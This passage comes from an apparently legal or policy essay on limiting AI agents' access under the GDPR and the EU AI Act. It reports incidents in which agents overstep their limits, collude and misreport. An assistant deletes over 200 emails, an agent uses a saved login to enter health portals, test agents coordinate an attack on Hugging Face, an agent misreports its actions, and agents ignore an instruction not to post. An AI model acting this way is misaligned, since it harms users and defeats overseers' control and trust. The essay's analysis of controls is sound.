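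Personal assistants have a similar problem with permissions. One user of the assistant OpenClaw told it only to suggest which emails to delete. The agent lost that instruction when it condensed its record of a long session, and then deleted more than 200 emails. It needed to read the inbox to make suggestions, so minimization would have left its access to the mail in place. Removing its permission to delete would have prevented the deletions. If a private person runs such an agent on her own computer, the GDPR probably does not require anyone to remove that permission.

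Agents sometimes also use access that nobody meant them to have. In September 2026 the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent entered government health portals. Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated the situation with a browser that had a saved login. The five models they tested used the login to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. The company that deploys an agent can remove a saved login, and data minimization gives it a reason to do so when the login gives access to personal data.

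Data minimization can limit the data an agent is given, but it does not stop the agent from breaking into other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents in environments that were supposed to be isolated. Some agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat and began to cooperate through a shared message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached some of its internal data and credentials. OpenAI could not have prevented this by limiting the personal data in the tests. If Hugging Face stored less personal data, intruders would find less of it, but its systems would be no harder to enter.

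### Keeping logs without keeping everything

To supervise an agent, a company needs a record of what the agent did, and that record usually contains personal data. This need grows with autonomy because, as Lahjouji and Colaco point out, a more autonomous agent writes its own queries and combines sources without anyone inspecting each step. The company cannot rely on the agent's own account instead, because agents sometimes misreport their actions, as Replit's did.

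The AEPD treats logs as both a safeguard and a danger. Logs let a company trace and audit what happened, and they discourage abuse. They can also amount to "hyper-surveillance" of the employees who use the agent, and staff may leak them or reuse them for other purposes. The regulator suggests recording the inputs, the data passed between intermediate steps, and even the settings that control randomness, so that a company can repeat and check a decision. But elsewhere it says logs should contain only essential information.

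It recommends deciding separately what each log is for. It also recommends keeping content out of the logs of shared components, replacing names with codes, and setting expiry periods that suit each component and type of data. People must also be able to exercise their rights over what the logs contain, including the right of access.

The retailer could follow this advice by keeping one line per request for a year, with the order number, the names of the fields opened, the recipient of any message and the amount paid. At 500 requests a day, that is 182,500 lines. After a leak, the retailer could use them to see whose data went out and where it went. The lines would still be personal data, because the retailer can link an order number to a customer, but they would not include the customer's remark about being in the hospital.

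The retailer could keep the full text of the agent's work for only 30 days, which would cover about 15,000 requests at any time. If it discovered an attack in the sixth week after it happened, it could tell customers what had happened but might be unable to explain why the agent obeyed. If its tests showed that attacks often take more than 30 days to discover, it could justify keeping the text longer.

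Investigators can sometimes explain a failure only by reading the full text of what the agents wrote. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, read the agents' messages and transcripts to find out how they had cooperated in the Hugging Face incident. A log of the time and type of each request would not have been enough. But a company can usually run tests without real customers' data, and it then has no data minimization reason to delete the transcripts. It can therefore keep full records of its tests and shorter records of its live operations.

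### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems whether or not they process personal data, so it can cover actions that the GDPR does not. Its most relevant duties apply to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how a system behaves, a description that fits prompt injection. A company that uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

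These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already subject to EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028.

They will also cover only some agents. The high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, education and parts of critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would qualify, but the retailer's refund agent, Clara's assistant and most of the agents in the incidents above probably would not. Amazon's agent comes closest, because the Act covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but a tool for fixing bugs is not really a safety component.

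Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have had separate duties since August 2025, including assessing serious risks and securing their models. Those duties do not cover which permissions the retailer gives its agent.

Where the Act does apply, human approval can stop harmful actions that data minimization doesn't prevent because they use no more data than necessary. When Wang, Alam and colleagues added a confirmation step to some of their rebuilt incidents, none of the five models caused harm. But the person confirming was simulated and approved only what the task called for. Real employees who approve hundreds of proposals a day will be less reliable.

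### The case for relying on data protection law anyway

The GDPR already applies to agents, whether or not they count as high-risk under the AI Act. Whoever deploys an agent decides which databases to connect and must justify the agent's access. The maximum fine for breaching data minimization is 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for breaching the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems.

Removing access is also more reliable than telling an agent not to use it. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt the first stage of the Hugging Face incident, in which agents lacked a key they needed and could ask for help on a message board. When the configuration listed the board, 11 of 35 agents posted there. When it listed a read-only copy instead, none of 70 did. In a slightly different version, the board stayed listed but the agents were told not to message one another, and 39 of 50 posted anyway.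 The test involved a message board rather than customer records, but it supports the general point that instructions are a weak substitute for technical limits.

Data minimization often takes little effort. A developer who tests with invented records has little trouble satisfying the principle, and no real data is lost if the agent deletes those records. A skeptic can reply that no authority has yet published a leading decision against an agent with too much access, so a company may decide to take the risk. A company may also pass a review of its data access and assume that its agent is safe, although nobody has checked what the agent can pay for or delete. Both objections are reasons to add other controls, but weak reasons to neglect minimization.
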